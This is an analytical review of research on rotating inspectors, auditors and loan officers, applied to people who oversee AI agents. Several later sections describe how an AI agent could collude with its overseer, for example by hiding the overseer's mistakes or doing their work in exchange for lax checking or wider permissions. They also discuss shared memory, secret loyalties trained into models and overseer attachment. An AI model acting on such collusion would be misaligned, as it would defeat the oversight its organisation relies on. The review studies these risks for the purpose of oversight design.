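The number of violations found also fell from one audit to the next, regardless of who did the audits. Auditors found about 0.9 fewer violations in a factory's second audit than in its first, 1.3 fewer in the third than in the second, and 0.6 fewer in the fourth than in the third. The total drop of 2.8 violations is about nine times the difference that a returning auditor made. Some factories may have learned to hide problems from auditors in general, but much of the decline could be due to repairs.

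Most of the decline in one auditor's findings over four visits had nothing to do with who was auditing, but a brand that saw the decline might blame it on the auditor's familiarity. The firm with the accounting agent could make the same mistake when its accountant's findings fall.

*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) links US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical-device plants to later recalls of devices made there. Recalls are a useful measure because they don't depend on what inspectors report. The data cover 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants from 2000 to 2006. The paper estimates the recall hazard, which is the rate at which recalls occur at a plant given its history up to that point. Compared with an investigator's first visit to a plant, the hazard was 21% higher after the same investigator's second visit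 and 57% higher after the third.

If returning investigators found less because plants had improved, recalls should have fallen. In *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, Siemsen suggests that familiarity may let a plant relax its standards. That would be worse than the inspector just missing more, because the plant's conduct would also decline.

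The investigators' ratings also became less informative. Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* (2017) reports that when an investigator was new to a plant, a good rating predicted a 31% lower risk of recall than a poor one. By the second visit, the rating no longer predicted recalls. Yet the online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* contains no sign that returning investigators gave the most serious rating less often. Someone who only counted serious ratings would probably have missed the decline.

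Recall counts are also an imperfect measure, because companies have some discretion over recalls, so the counts reflect managers' decisions as well as the quality of the devices. Medical Xpress' *Medical device managers rely on physicians to screen out defects* (2018) describes a behavioural study in which some managers relied on doctors to spot detectable defects instead of recalling the product. Others seemed to put off a recall until they understood the cause.

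Returning investigators' ratings predict recalls less well than new investigators' ratings do. This suggests that the additional recalls are not a sign of good inspection. If they happened because investigators who know the plant find defects that a stranger would miss, returning investigators' ratings should be the better predictor.

The FDA also didn't assign investigators at random, so it might have sent the same people back to troubled plants. But in the appendix, neither a plant's last rating nor its recent recalls predicted whether it would see a familiar investigator, and the link between repeat visits and recalls holds when the sample includes only routine inspections. Plants whose devices needed the FDA's most demanding form of approval did see familiar investigators more often. The researchers adjusted for this, though perhaps not completely. The figure for third visits is also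 less reliable than the one for second visits, because the data include only 171 third visits, compared with 1,285 second visits.

The appendix separates two kinds of repeat visit. In 73% of repeat visits, the investigator had also done the plant's previous inspection, and these back-to-back visits account for the rise in recalls. When a colleague had inspected the plant in between, the recall hazard was about 40% lower. This result comes from an after-the-fact analysis of 423 visits, so it could well shrink in other data. If it holds up, the problem is consecutive inspections by the same person, and knowing the plant may be an advantage.

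Ball nonetheless favours never sending an investigator to the same plant twice. The researchers estimate that this would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, for $800,000 in extra travel. This estimate assumes that repeat visits cause the additional recalls.

### How much depends on who inspects

Inspectors differ a great deal, and rotation doesn't change that. Jin and Lee used their model to estimate what would happen if Florida assigned inspectors at random, and what would happen if every inspector were as strict as the strictest one.

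| Violations reported per inspection | Actual assignment | Random assignment | Everyone as strict as the strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1.62 | 1.90 | 5.02 |
| Risk factors | 2.54 | 2.92 | 8.81 |
| Non-critical | 3.75 | 4.17 | 9.38 |

Under random assignment, more than 80% of inspections would be first visits, compared with 27% in reality. Inspectors would report 11 to 18% more violations, mostly because inspectors who are new to a site pay more attention. Training every inspector to be as strict as the strictest one would increase reported violations by 12 to 17 times as much as random assignment would. Jin and Lee conclude that random rotation is more cost-effective only if this training would cost more than 12 to 17 times as much as rotation.

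Rotation would leave inspectors time for fewer visits, because they would travel further. Across all three categories, random assignment raises the number of violations found per inspection by about 14%. If the extra travel reduced the number of inspections by more than about 12%, inspectors would find fewer violations in total than before. Florida was already short of inspectors and, in most years, carried out fewer than two regular inspections per restaurant, although its rules called for three.

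The ratio of 12 to 17 probably overstates what training can do. The strictest of 358 inspectors probably ranks first partly by chance, and for risk factors only 8 inspectors differed reliably from the benchmark. Probably no course could triple what an average inspector reports, either. Strict inspectors also aren't necessarily accurate. The data include no count of false alarms, so some of the extra violations may be things a reasonable inspector would let pass.

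A threefold increase is also impossible for an overseer who already does well. The accountant in the earlier example caught 30 of the agent's 40 errors. If a fresh look raised that by 15%, the accountant would catch four or five more, while a perfect accountant would catch ten more. The choice of person still matters more than the fresh look, but only by a factor of about two. It matters most when the current overseer misses most problems.

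Drug plant inspectors also differ from one another, as restaurant inspectors do. Macher, Mayo and Nickerson, in *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, studied 14,162 FDA inspections of drug plants by 783 investigators. Some investigators were 30% more likely than the median investigator to impose a sanction, and others were 20% less likely. Manufacturers and investigators told the researchers that this unpredictability discourages plants from improving their production methods. A plant that keeps its methods the same can argue that the last investigator approved them.

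Making inspectors more alike in strictness doesn't by itself help them catch more violations. In Jin and Lee's simulation, if every inspector had average strictness, they would report 8% fewer critical violations than they do now.

In the factory audits, a team's training and gender mix mattered at least as much as whether one of its members had been there before. Short and colleagues found that each additional training course taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more reported violations per audit. By that estimate, two courses would roughly offset the effect of including a returning auditor. All-female and mixed teams reported 5 to 7% more violations than all-male teams, compared with a 4% difference for familiarity. A client who asked only for a new auditor could therefore easily end up with a worse one, because the new team might differ in these other ways.

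### Experience with other sites

In Florida, inspectors also found fewer violations as they gained experience, even at restaurants they had never visited. Those who had done 30 or fewer inspections reported 18 to 27% more violations than inspectors with more experience. The model gives each inspector a separate baseline, so the gap can't be due simply to recruits being more careful people than veterans. Jin and Lee suggest that novices remember their training best and are still learning where to look.

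Workload had a similar effect. Inspectors found nearly 4% fewer violations for each inspection they had already done that day. By the fifth inspection, they found about 14% fewer, a drop as large as the one between a first and second visit. Spreading the work more evenly might therefore achieve as much as changing the inspector.

The effect of experience varied between studies. Longer-serving factory auditors reported more violations, but the increase shrank with time, and Short and colleagues' estimates imply that reported violations peak at about nine years of service. Macher and colleagues found that investigators who had done more inspections in the past 12 months were more likely to report serious problems at drug plants. In the medical-device data, an investigator's experience at other plants made almost no difference to recalls.

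A plausible explanation is that some problems, such as a dirty floor, are easy for anyone with a checklist to see, while others are hidden. Managers of factory auditors told Short and colleagues that experience teaches tricks of the trade, such as how to detect that a factory employs children when none are there on the day of the audit. Inspectors probably need fresh eyes to notice visible problems they might otherwise skip, and experience to find hidden ones.

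An AI agent can make both obvious mistakes and hidden ones. Any attentive accountant should notice an invoice booked in the wrong month. It takes more skill to discover that an agent reached an acceptable answer by a bad method, as when one used a single fruit fly to represent a whole group. An overseer who rotates in is new to the agent, but if they have already reviewed hundreds of others, they may have the skill to find hidden errors but little of a novice's alertness to obvious ones.

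## When does a long relationship turn into collusion?

Collusion is an understanding, spoken or not, by which an overseer and the party they oversee both gain at the expense of those the overseer works for. An inspector who has such an understanding with a restaurant's owner won't report a rat that runs across the floor, though even an inattentive inspector would. Florida's restaurant inspectors found fewer violations on their second visit, but Jin and Lee saw little sign that the inspectors got anything in return.

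### Why a supervisor would hide the truth

Economists usually start from the model in Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985, revised 1986), which has three levels. An agent does the work, and a principal wants it done well but can't see how hard the agent is trying. A supervisor between them sees more than the principal does and reports to the principal. In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts, and an engineer checks a sample and tells the owner how many were faulty.

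If the owner can see every payment, the owner can simply pay the engineer a fixed wage whatever the report contains, so that the engineer has no reason to lie, and pay the worker according to the report.

Now suppose the worker can reward the engineer in secret. The worker earns less for every fault the engineer reports, so both gain if the engineer reports fewer faults and they share the worker's extra pay. In this example the engineer's reports become worthless, and the owner would do better not to hire an engineer. Tirole acknowledges that the case is extreme. If the owner can later observe something related to the quality of the parts, tying the engineer's pay to it restores some of the incentive to be honest.

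Secret rewards usually take forms other than money, because money leaves evidence. Workers can reward a foreman by not striking or complaining, and a defence contractor can hire the officials it used to deal with. Tirole also counts mutual affection and respect as rewards. No court will enforce such a bargain, so it depends largely on both sides expecting to deal with each other again. The agent can easily tell whether the supervisor is keeping the bargain, because the agent knows what there was to hide, but the principal would need a very long record to tell a loyal supervisor from a disloyal one.

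Economists had mostly seen long relationships as a way to get better information. Tirole argues that a long-standing supervisor may pass on less information despite knowing more. One suggested remedy is to make supervisors switch agents fairly often.

The two sides can also agree to collude before any checking takes place. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cases where the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. This would be harder to detect in an office. An accountant who finds a false entry and hides it has told a lie that someone might uncover, but one who gets something for never opening the file looks exactly like a colleague who is merely complacent.

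### How often the pair has to meet

A simple repeated game shows when rotation would break such a bargain. Suppose the accountant from the earlier example passes entries that ought to fail, and the accounting agent does the accountant favours in return. The accountant gains g from each round they spend together. In any round, the accountant can report the agent and gain t more than by going along, but only once. After that, the agent never does this accountant another favour.

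Let r be the share of rounds in which these two meet, assuming that the firm picks an accountant at random each time. Let d be the value today of a gain of 1 in the next round. It is below 1 because people are impatient and because the arrangement might end. By betraying the agent, the accountant gives up the following future gains:

g·r·(d + d² + d³ + …) = g·r·d/(1 − d)

Collusion can last if these are worth at least as much as the betrayal:

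g·r·d/(1 − d) ≥ t

With g = 1, t = 3 and d = 0.9, the fraction d/(1 − d) equals 9, so everything depends on r.

| Accountants in the pool | Share of rounds together (r) | Value of future favours | Can collusion last when t = 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | Yes |
| 2 | 1/2 | 4.5 | Yes |
| 3 | 1/3 | 3 | Only just |
| 4 | 1/4 | 2.25 | No |

Alternating between two accountants would therefore not stop the collusion here, but a pool of four would. With three, the result is close enough to depend on how they rotate. If each accountant returned exactly every third round instead of at random, future favours would be worth about 2.7, and the bargain would fail.

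A firm can change t as well as the size of the pool. If it paid a bonus that raised t to 10, even a permanent accountant would do better by reporting the agent. But if reporting brings only paperwork and awkward questions about earlier approvals, t is zero or negative, and no amount of rotation makes reporting attractive. This may well be the usual situation for people who oversee AI agents, since few firms are likely to pay them for each error they find.

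The result is also very sensitive to d. At d = 0.99, future favours are worth 99 to a permanent accountant, and collusion could survive in a pool of 33. A pair that meets many times a day could well have a d close to 0.99, if each meeting is still worth as much.

When the condition is met, a collusive bargain could sustain itself, but the formula doesn't predict how often people will strike one. Someone has to make the first move without knowing how the other side will react, and many people would refuse however much they stood to gain.

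### Bribes in the laboratory

In 1998 the German government told its departments to rotate staff in posts vulnerable to corruption. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested the idea on students in Bonn, who played a game for real money. The instructions never mentioned bribery, but one player was in effect a firm and the other a public official.

In each round, the firm could offer the official between 1 and 9 talers, the game's currency, for a fee of 2 talers. An official who accepted received three times the amount offered. The official then chose between an honest option, which paid the firm and the official 36 talers each, and a harmful one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 but cost each of the other 16 people in the session 3 talers. Every accepted bribe also carried a 0.3% risk that the firm and the official would both be disqualified and lose everything they had earned.

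An official who accepts a bribe of 6 talers and picks the harmful option ends up with 48 talers, as does the firm. Cheating the firm by taking the bribe and picking the honest option would give the official 54, but the official can gain those extra 6 talers only once. An official who keeps the bargain earns 12 talers more than in a round without a bribe, and can do so each time the firm comes back.

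In an earlier experiment by Abbink and two colleagues, 18 pairs played 30 rounds without changing partners. Abbink compared them with 54 new students whose partners changed at random every round. With changing partners, the average offer fell from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and officials chose the harmful option in 14.3% of rounds, down from 43.3%. This was partly because firms offered less, but officials who received an offer were also less likely to return the favour.

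Some bribery survived, however. Officials still harmed everyone else in about one round in seven, although they couldn't expect a reward from the same firm. The fixed pairs also colluded more than purely self-interested players would. All the players knew the game had 30 rounds. In the last round the official has nothing to lose by cheating the firm, so the firm shouldn't offer a bribe. That removes the reason to keep the bargain in round 29, and the same argument works back to round 1. People evidently don't reason this way, or they value returning a favour for its own sake.

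The experiment may also overstate the effect of rotation in an office. Abbink re-matched the students within groups of three firms and three officials, without telling them how small the groups were. Each firm therefore met the same official about every third round. With 27 rounds to go, a pair could expect nine more meetings, each worth 12 talers to the official, who stood to gain only 6 talers by cheating. Those meetings could have made the bargain worth keeping, but the players couldn't recognise each other. An accountant on a rota of three would know which agent they were working with, and the agent could identify the accountant from its notes.

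*Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) reports later experiments in which officials in both countries returned favours less often when their partners changed. German firms seemed to anticipate this and offered fewer and smaller bribes, but Chinese firms did not cut back significantly. According to *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a review by the anti-corruption research centre U4, Bühren attributes the difference to *guanxi*, strong Chinese norms of reciprocity that may lead a firm to expect even a stranger to return a favour.

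*Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* (2021) reports a Czech experiment in which rotation didn't change the share of firms that offered bribes, but did reduce the share of bribes that officials accepted and the number of harmful decisions they made. The official's role is the closest to an overseer's, so the agreement about officials matters more here than the disagreement about firms.

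Having overseers decide in groups is not an obvious substitute for rotating them. In *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015) found more corruption when groups decided than when individuals did, among both bribe payers and bribe takers.

### What happens in real customs offices

Customs services commonly rotate staff, but few researchers have measured the results. The most striking success U4 describes was in Moldova, which rotated 168 customs staff in the second half of 2002. After 80% of the staff at the Cahul office had moved, the office collected more revenue in one week than in the previous month. The customs administration reported this itself, and one week at one office is weak evidence. In a Kenyan survey of 107 customs workers, 70% agreed that rotation had increased revenue, but the survey measured only their opinions.

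Rotation has also clearly failed in some cases. Corrupt networks in Serbia in the 1990s adapted quickly when officials moved to new border crossings. In Benin, officials paid bribes to be posted to lucrative places and then took more once they arrived, partly to recover what they had paid. A secretary in Mexico's customs administration sold the secret rotation schedule to criminal groups. Rotation can also fail when a broker stays in one place and gets to know each new official, because clients can then buy access through the broker without building a relationship of their own.

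Madagascar's main port, Toamasina, provides better evidence. Its computer system was supposed to assign each import declaration to an inspector at random. The port had about 16 inspectors, so any one of them should have handled only about one in 16 of a broker's declarations. With the numbers in the game above, that is far too few for collusion to last. But Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2021) found in *Corruption in Customs* that certain brokers and inspectors were paired much more often than chance would explain.

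These suspicious pairings covered 10% of all declarations. Inspectors cleared these declarations faster and were less likely to report fraud, although the goods showed more signs of tax evasion. The researchers estimate that the declarations would have brought in 26% more tax without the excess pairings. They didn't observe bribes but think brokers paid the port's IT staff or its manager for the inspector they wanted. How long an inspector had worked at the port was by far the strongest predictor of whether they handled such declarations.

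Ordinary performance figures would not have exposed the inspectors involved. They attracted the most valuable shipments, so they collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues even while leaving much of what was owed uncollected. A firm that judged an AI's overseer by the volume or value of the work they approved could likewise miss collusion.

In November 2017, the customs service handed the random draw to an outside company, and the suspicious pairings almost disappeared, but they returned about four months later. Some IT staff had switched off the automatic notice that told the company about new declarations, and about 7% of declarations bypassed the draw. Those declarations went disproportionately to the inspectors whom the brokers had favoured before. People apparently went to a lot of trouble to restore the familiar pairings, which is good evidence that random assignment had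 threatened the arrangement.

But random assignment didn't prevent collusion in Tunisia, where a computer also assigns customs officials to shipments. For *Corruption Dynamics in International Trade*, Leone, Grubman and Mbarek (2022) recruited 18 customs traders to record what happened to their shipments, including any bribes. The traders paid bribes in 57% of transactions and evaded an average of $1,202 in tax per shipment. They paid a bribe without evading any tax in only about 4% of cases, so most of the bribery was collusion, not extortion. When nearly everyone expects a bribe to work, a trader and an official can collude without knowing each other.

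Chance had still brought some traders and officials together more often than others, so the researchers could estimate the effect of a longer relationship. They found that it increased tax evasion and reduced bribes. They attribute this to trust, which makes the deal less risky, so the official needs less compensation for taking part. They give the example of a shipment on which $100 in tax is due. The first time, the trader might evade $20 and pay the official $10. Later, the trader might evade $40 and pay the official only $8. Someone tracking the size of the bribes would conclude that the problem was shrinking, even though the state's loss had doubled.

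### What an AI could offer its overseer

All of these bargains are between people. We can only speculate about whether an AI agent and its overseer would reach one, but the model at least indicates what they would need to do so.

An accounting agent and the accountant who oversees it could collude without exchanging money. The agent could save the accountant time by writing the review notes the accountant is supposed to write, or by doing the accountant's other work. It could also leave the accountant's mistakes out of its summaries. In return, the accountant could approve doubtful entries, widen the agent's permissions, or keep quiet about its errors. The accountant could get a quiet month-end this way, much as Tirole's foreman gets a quiet workshop for siding with the workers.

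A bargain like this would only require the agent's behaviour to depend on what the overseer does in return. The agent wouldn't have to plot, or want anything in the human sense. Simply producing whatever the overseer likes is sycophancy, an AI's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It becomes collusion only if the overseer checks less in exchange.

Corruption may not require an exchange of favours. In a laboratory experiment, Schram, Zheng and Doğan, in *Friend or foe*, found corruption based on social ties alone, though bribery replaced it once participants could pay bribes. People can form ties to an AI too, but the experiment doesn't show that those ties would have the same effect.

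### Whether the agent needs a memory

Clearing an agent's memory would remove the threat that sustains collusion in the repeated game. An agent that doesn't remember the accountant's betrayal can't punish it by withholding favours, so the accountant loses nothing by reporting the agent. The accountant might also be the only one who remembers what the two had agreed.

This wouldn't prevent every kind of collusion. The two sides could exchange favours within a single session, as the strangers in Abbink's experiment did within a single round. The accountant could also restate the terms at the start of each session, and the same model would probably respond much the same way each time. If the accountant gains nothing by reporting the agent, the bargain doesn't need a threat behind it. The agent could also learn how the accountant had behaved from records outside its memory, such as old approval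 notes in a shared folder.

Sharing memory between agents would have the opposite effect. Suppose a firm rotates four accountants at random among four agents. Any one pair meets in a quarter of the rounds, so with the earlier numbers the future is worth 2.25 to an accountant, and collusion fails. But if the four agents share one set of notes, an accountant who reports one of them could lose the favours of all four. Then r is back to 1 and the future is worth 9, as it would be if the accountant always worked with the same agent. Collusion therefore depends on how often the accountant meets any agent that has a record of the report.

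A single agent can also build a reputation among many overseers. Each accountant in a pool of four oversees the agent only occasionally, but the agent has an overseer in every round. If the accountants talk to one another, an agent that broke a promise to one would lose the cooperation of all four, so its promises could be credible even to an accountant who will never work with it again. This effect is stronger when copies share the same weights, because what an accountant learns from one copy is fairly good evidence of how another will behave.

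Such a reputation makes the agent's promises reliable but doesn't stop the accountant from reporting the agent. A firm still gains something by rotating its overseers, as long as they benefit from reporting and the agents don't tell each other who reported them.

### Dishonest people with willing machines

Experiments have shown that people and AI systems can act dishonestly together, but not that long relationships cause this. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Among those who had a machine report for them and told it only how far to favour profit over accuracy, no more than 16% chose full honesty.

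The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language for either AI language models or human assistants. When the instructions called for outright cheating, the models complied far more often than the humans. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may comply less often.

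In Tirole's terms, the experiments concern an overseer who already wants to cheat and needs a partner. A human subordinate may refuse or report the request, which protects the organisation, and an AI that complies removes that protection. But the AI didn't propose the cheating or gain from it, and each task involved only a brief interaction. The results are therefore evidence that AI can assist with human misconduct, but only weak evidence about what happens after an overseer and an AI have worked together for months.

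*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns of a far more dangerous partnership, between AI systems and a leader trying to seize power illegally. Such leaders have usually needed many people to cooperate, and some of those people can refuse. AI systems loyal to the leader, rather than to the institution or the law, could do the same work without refusing. The report also warns that a developer or intruder could secretly build such loyalties into a model.

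This forecast is about extreme cases, but even in an ordinary pairing, an agent with memory could come to treat one person's wishes as the organisation's policy. If the accountant asked it to keep a failed reconciliation out of the report to the finance director, an agent loyal to the firm should refuse, while one loyal to the accountant would comply. Changing the accountant and clearing the notes could break a loyalty that had grown out of those notes, but neither step would remove a loyalty trained into the weights, since every new instance would have it too.

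### Overseers who become attached

People can also come to defend an AI without getting favours in return. In June 2022, Nitasha Tiku reported in the *Washington Post* on Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing whether the company's chatbot system LaMDA produced discriminatory or hateful language. Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA was sentient and looked for a lawyer to represent it. Google rejected the claim, put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules, and later dismissed him.

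Ordinary users have done something similar in larger numbers. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and some described it as losing a friend. OpenAI restored the older model for paying customers within days. Some of the protesters just preferred the way GPT-4o worked, which is a reasonable complaint and not a sign of impaired judgement.

Lemoine is one person, and the protesters were a self-selected group of users who weren't responsible for checking the model for anyone else. Both cases show that attachment can lead people to defend an AI, but neither includes a count of missed errors, so they don't show that attached people catch fewer of them. An attached overseer might even read more of the agent's work than an indifferent one. The risk is greatest when the overseer has to recommend restricting the agent, wiping its memory or shutting it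 down, because someone who would miss the agent has a personal stake in the decision.

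## What is lost and gained when the overseer changes?

Replacing an overseer ends any bargain or attachment between that person and the party they oversaw. It can also change how overseers behave before they leave, because they know someone else will soon look through their work. But the organisation loses some of what the departing overseer knew. Banks, audit firms and hospitals change the person in charge often enough that researchers have measured some of these effects.

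### Loan officers who expect a successor

*Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied 100 loan officers at a multinational bank in Argentina, who handled 1,248 small and medium-sized companies. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a company and then rated its risk of default every month. Officers could choose a rating from 1 (the safest) to 3, unless the company was already in default, which required a 4 or 5. An officer who downgraded a company was therefore admitting that their own lending advice might have been poor.

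The bank recommended that no officer stay with a company for more than three years. Of the pairings that reached 34 months, 58% ended within the next three months. Pairings had started on different dates, so an officer could be about to lose one company and still have two years left with another. The researchers compared each rating with the ratings that other banks gave the same company in the same month. This let them separate changes in the officer's candour from changes in the company's finances.

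At the end of an officer's first year with a company, companies rated 2 were about 20 percentage points more likely to default than companies rated 1, after adjustment for other banks' ratings. By the end of the second year the difference had disappeared, so the officer's ratings added no information to other banks' ratings. At the end of the third year, when a successor was probably about to take over, the difference was 28 points. Officers had been giving good ratings to companies that were heading for trouble, and they corrected many of these ratings in the final year. The bank's lending also followed the ratings more closely that year.

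Officers who ended up keeping their companies showed the same pattern, so the prospect of a successor was enough to produce it. The bank also had a computer-generated rating, based on documents that officers had to collect every month, and its accuracy didn't follow this cycle. Officers were evidently still gathering information, and they seem to have known about the problems without reporting them.

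They had good reason to. An officer who downgraded a company in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer companies. A downgrade in the first six months didn't hurt the officer, since someone else had usually made the loans. But if a successor downgraded the company soon after taking over, the previous officer was hurt more than if they had reported the bad news themselves. Hertzberg and colleagues say the harm was two to four times as large in one passage and four to five times in another. The oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were presumably well established, didn't change their ratings as rotation approached.

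The researchers explain this with a model of reputation. Skilled officers make sounder loans and are better at noticing when a loan has gone bad. A bad loan therefore counts against the officer who made it, but reporting it counts partly in the officer's favour.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a successor can tip the balance. Suppose half of all officers are skilled. Skilled officers' loans are sound 70% of the time, and unskilled officers' loans 30% of the time. When a loan is bad, a skilled officer has a 65% chance of noticing and an unskilled one 35%. If an officer reports a bad loan, the bank should estimate the chance that this officer is skilled as:

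(0.3 × 0.65) ÷ (0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.35) = 44%

The same reasoning covers the other cases, if the bank assumes that officers report whatever they notice.

| What happens | Chance that the officer is skilled, in the bank's view |
|---|---|
| The officer reports the bad loan | 44% |
| The officer keeps quiet and there is no successor | 52% |
| The officer keeps quiet and a successor reports it | 19% |
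| The officer keeps quiet and a successor finds nothing | 59% |

Without a successor, an officer who has noticed a bad loan does better by keeping quiet. A successor of unknown skill has a 50% chance of noticing it, so keeping quiet leads to 19% or 59% with equal odds. The 39% average is worse than the 44% for admitting it. If the successor's chance of noticing were below about 30%, keeping quiet would again be better.

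### When nobody can assign the blame

*Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) found that rotation did harm at an Indian bank, which also moved its officers after about three years. The study covered more than 43,000 one-year crop loans that 44 officers had made at 14 rural branches. The farmers kept no proper accounts, filed no tax returns and had no public credit history, so the officers had to rely on soft information, knowledge about the overseen party that is hard to write down, verify or pass on. For example, an officer had to judge whether a farmer was honest, had relatives who would help in a bad year, or planned to spend the money on a family ceremony.

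Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected term were 10% more likely to default than earlier loans. The increase was 18% for the last three months and 22% for the last month. A successor would probably have to collect these loans. If one failed, the bank couldn't tell whether the first officer had chosen the farmer badly or the second had neglected the loan, so neither had much to lose by doing less.

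The handover itself might have caused the defaults by ending the relationship between officer and farmer. To check, the researchers looked at officers who stayed longer than expected and so collected loans they had expected to leave behind. Those loans also did worse than others, so at least part of the problem was careless selection. There is weaker evidence that successors slacked too, since defaults among the loans that changed hands rose with the length of time the successor had been in charge.

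Where the bank did have a record, its officers behaved more like the ones in Argentina. Near the end of their terms, they were less likely to lend to farmers with past defaults, which a successor could easily look up. Expecting a successor seems to have made them more careful, but only about things in the files.

Bhowal and colleagues attribute the difference between the two banks to how much of the information was verifiable. The Argentine officers also relied on impressions, such as whether a company's managers were trustworthy, but they probably needed evidence to justify a downgrade. The studies also measured different things. The Argentine study measured how honestly officers reported on loans they had already made, and the Indian study measured how carefully officers made new ones. An approaching handover may well make the same person more candid about past work and less careful about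 work whose results will only appear later.

The Indian percentages may not apply elsewhere. Borrowers missed the due date on 63% of all the loans, partly because local politicians make it hard for banks to seize a farmer's land. But the incentive to neglect work that someone else will inherit is fairly common.

### Audit partners in China and the United States

When an audit firm checks a company's accounts, one of the firm's partners leads the work. Many countries require that partner to change every few years, even if the company keeps the same firm. The new partner can usually read the previous partner's files, so auditing is probably more like the Argentine bank than the Indian one.

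Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, studied 6,341 company-years in China from 2006 to 2010. Audit firms there have to tell the Ministry of Finance what profit a listed company reported before the audit, so the records show whether the auditor made the company correct its figures. Corrections were more frequent in a departing partner's last year before a mandatory change and in the successor's first year.

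The increase in the last year seems to have happened because the departing partner expected a successor. An article with the same title from CUHK Business School, where Zhang works, explains that a successor who finds the earlier audits unsatisfactory may tell colleagues, which would damage the departing partner's reputation in the firm. The increase in the following year suggests that the new partner still found things the departing partner had missed or left alone. Companies might also have caused more corrections that year by trying bolder accounting on the new partner, but that wouldn't explain the increase the year before.

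*On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) found that, on average, audit quality in the United States didn't decline over a partner's five-year term, and found little sign that a new partner improved it. The paper used confidential data from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms, on 3,333 clients of six large firms between 2008 and 2014. It measured quality partly by whether a company later had to restate its accounts and whether inspectors found the audit deficient. CFO Dive quotes Robert Whited, who worked on a US study of partner rotation, as also finding no improvement in the first year or two.

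The length of the term is unlikely to explain the difference between the countries. Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be short enough to prevent a decline in the US, but the normal limit in China was also five years. They also suggest, more convincingly, that American auditors face a serious risk of lawsuits, regular inspections, and scrutiny from investors and analysts, which leave less for a successor to deter or discover.

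The studies also counted different events. The Chinese corrections are errors that the auditor caught before the company published its accounts. Most of the American measures, such as restatements, reflect errors that got into the published accounts. The American measure closest to catching an error is the announcement of a restatement, which often means that someone has just discovered an old mistake. Those announcements were more frequent in the first two years after a change of partner. The two studies therefore agree more than their headline results suggest. New partners probably do find some old errors, but in the US this didn't make the accounts they went on to audit noticeably more reliable.

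American audit teams also spent more hours in a new partner's first two years, and the firm earned lower fees from the client in the first year. Since the extra hours helped keep quality unchanged, a company that rotated the people overseeing its AI agents without giving newcomers extra time might well do worse.

More disruptive changes of overseer had larger effects, which seem to have been both good and bad. When a company switched to another audit firm, the new auditors were more likely to report serious weaknesses in the company's internal controls, which suggests that they took a fresh look. But PCAOB inspectors were also more likely to find deficiencies in the new firm's audits, which suggests that it didn't yet know the client well.

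### Successors who know their predecessors

Audit firms often choose the next partner for a large client well in advance, so that the newcomer can shadow the outgoing partner. The American data is consistent with this. For larger clients, the lead partner worked fewer hours in the last year of the term, but partners as a group worked more, and the new lead partner's hours didn't jump the year after. Shadowing preserves knowledge that a sudden change would lose. But it may also pass on the predecessor's assumptions and make the successor partly responsible for decisions they are supposed to review with fresh eyes.

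A successor who knows the predecessor may also be reluctant to expose them. The Argentine loan officers all worked in one building, and a successor's downgrade still seriously damaged a predecessor's career. Knowing each other might weaken the threat of exposure, but it evidently doesn't remove it.

The threat that a successor will expose mistakes should be weaker if the predecessor is coming back. If two accountants take turns overseeing the same AI agent, one who exposes the other's mistakes risks the same at the next change, so they could easily settle into leaving old mistakes alone. US rules make a lead audit partner wait five years before returning to a client, up from two before the reforms that followed Enron's collapse. Some commentators objected to shorter breaks because a partner could stay close to the client in another role and then take over again.

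Returning has advantages too. At the medical-device plants, recalls were less frequent after a familiar investigator's visit if a colleague had made the previous visit. However, unlike loan officers, those investigators weren't reporting on their own work. None of these studies compared successors who expected their predecessor to return with those who didn't.

### Handovers during surgery

An anaesthetist whose shift ends during an operation may hand the patient over to a colleague. The colleague then has a few minutes to learn what the first anaesthetist knows, and a lost detail could be fatal.

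Philip Jones and colleagues (2018) studied more than 300,000 operations in Ontario. According to IHPI (2018), a health policy institute at the University of Michigan, among patients whose anaesthetist changed, 44% died, returned to hospital or had a major complication within 30 days, compared with 29% of patients who had the same anaesthetist throughout. After adjusting for other differences, Jones and colleagues estimated one additional bad outcome for every 15 handovers, or about 7 percentage points, which is less than half the raw gap of 15 points.

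Observational studies disagree about whether anesthesia handovers harm patients. *Intraoperative Transitions of Anesthesia Care* estimated that each handover raised the risk of death or serious harm in hospital by 8%, and *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality* linked handovers to more deaths among 102,156 heart surgery patients. *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications* found no link between handovers and complications, and it cites an earlier study of over 140,000 cases at an American university hospital that also found none. It also points out that long operations are more likely both to outlast a shift and to go badly. Statistical adjustment may not fully remove that effect from the studies that found harm.

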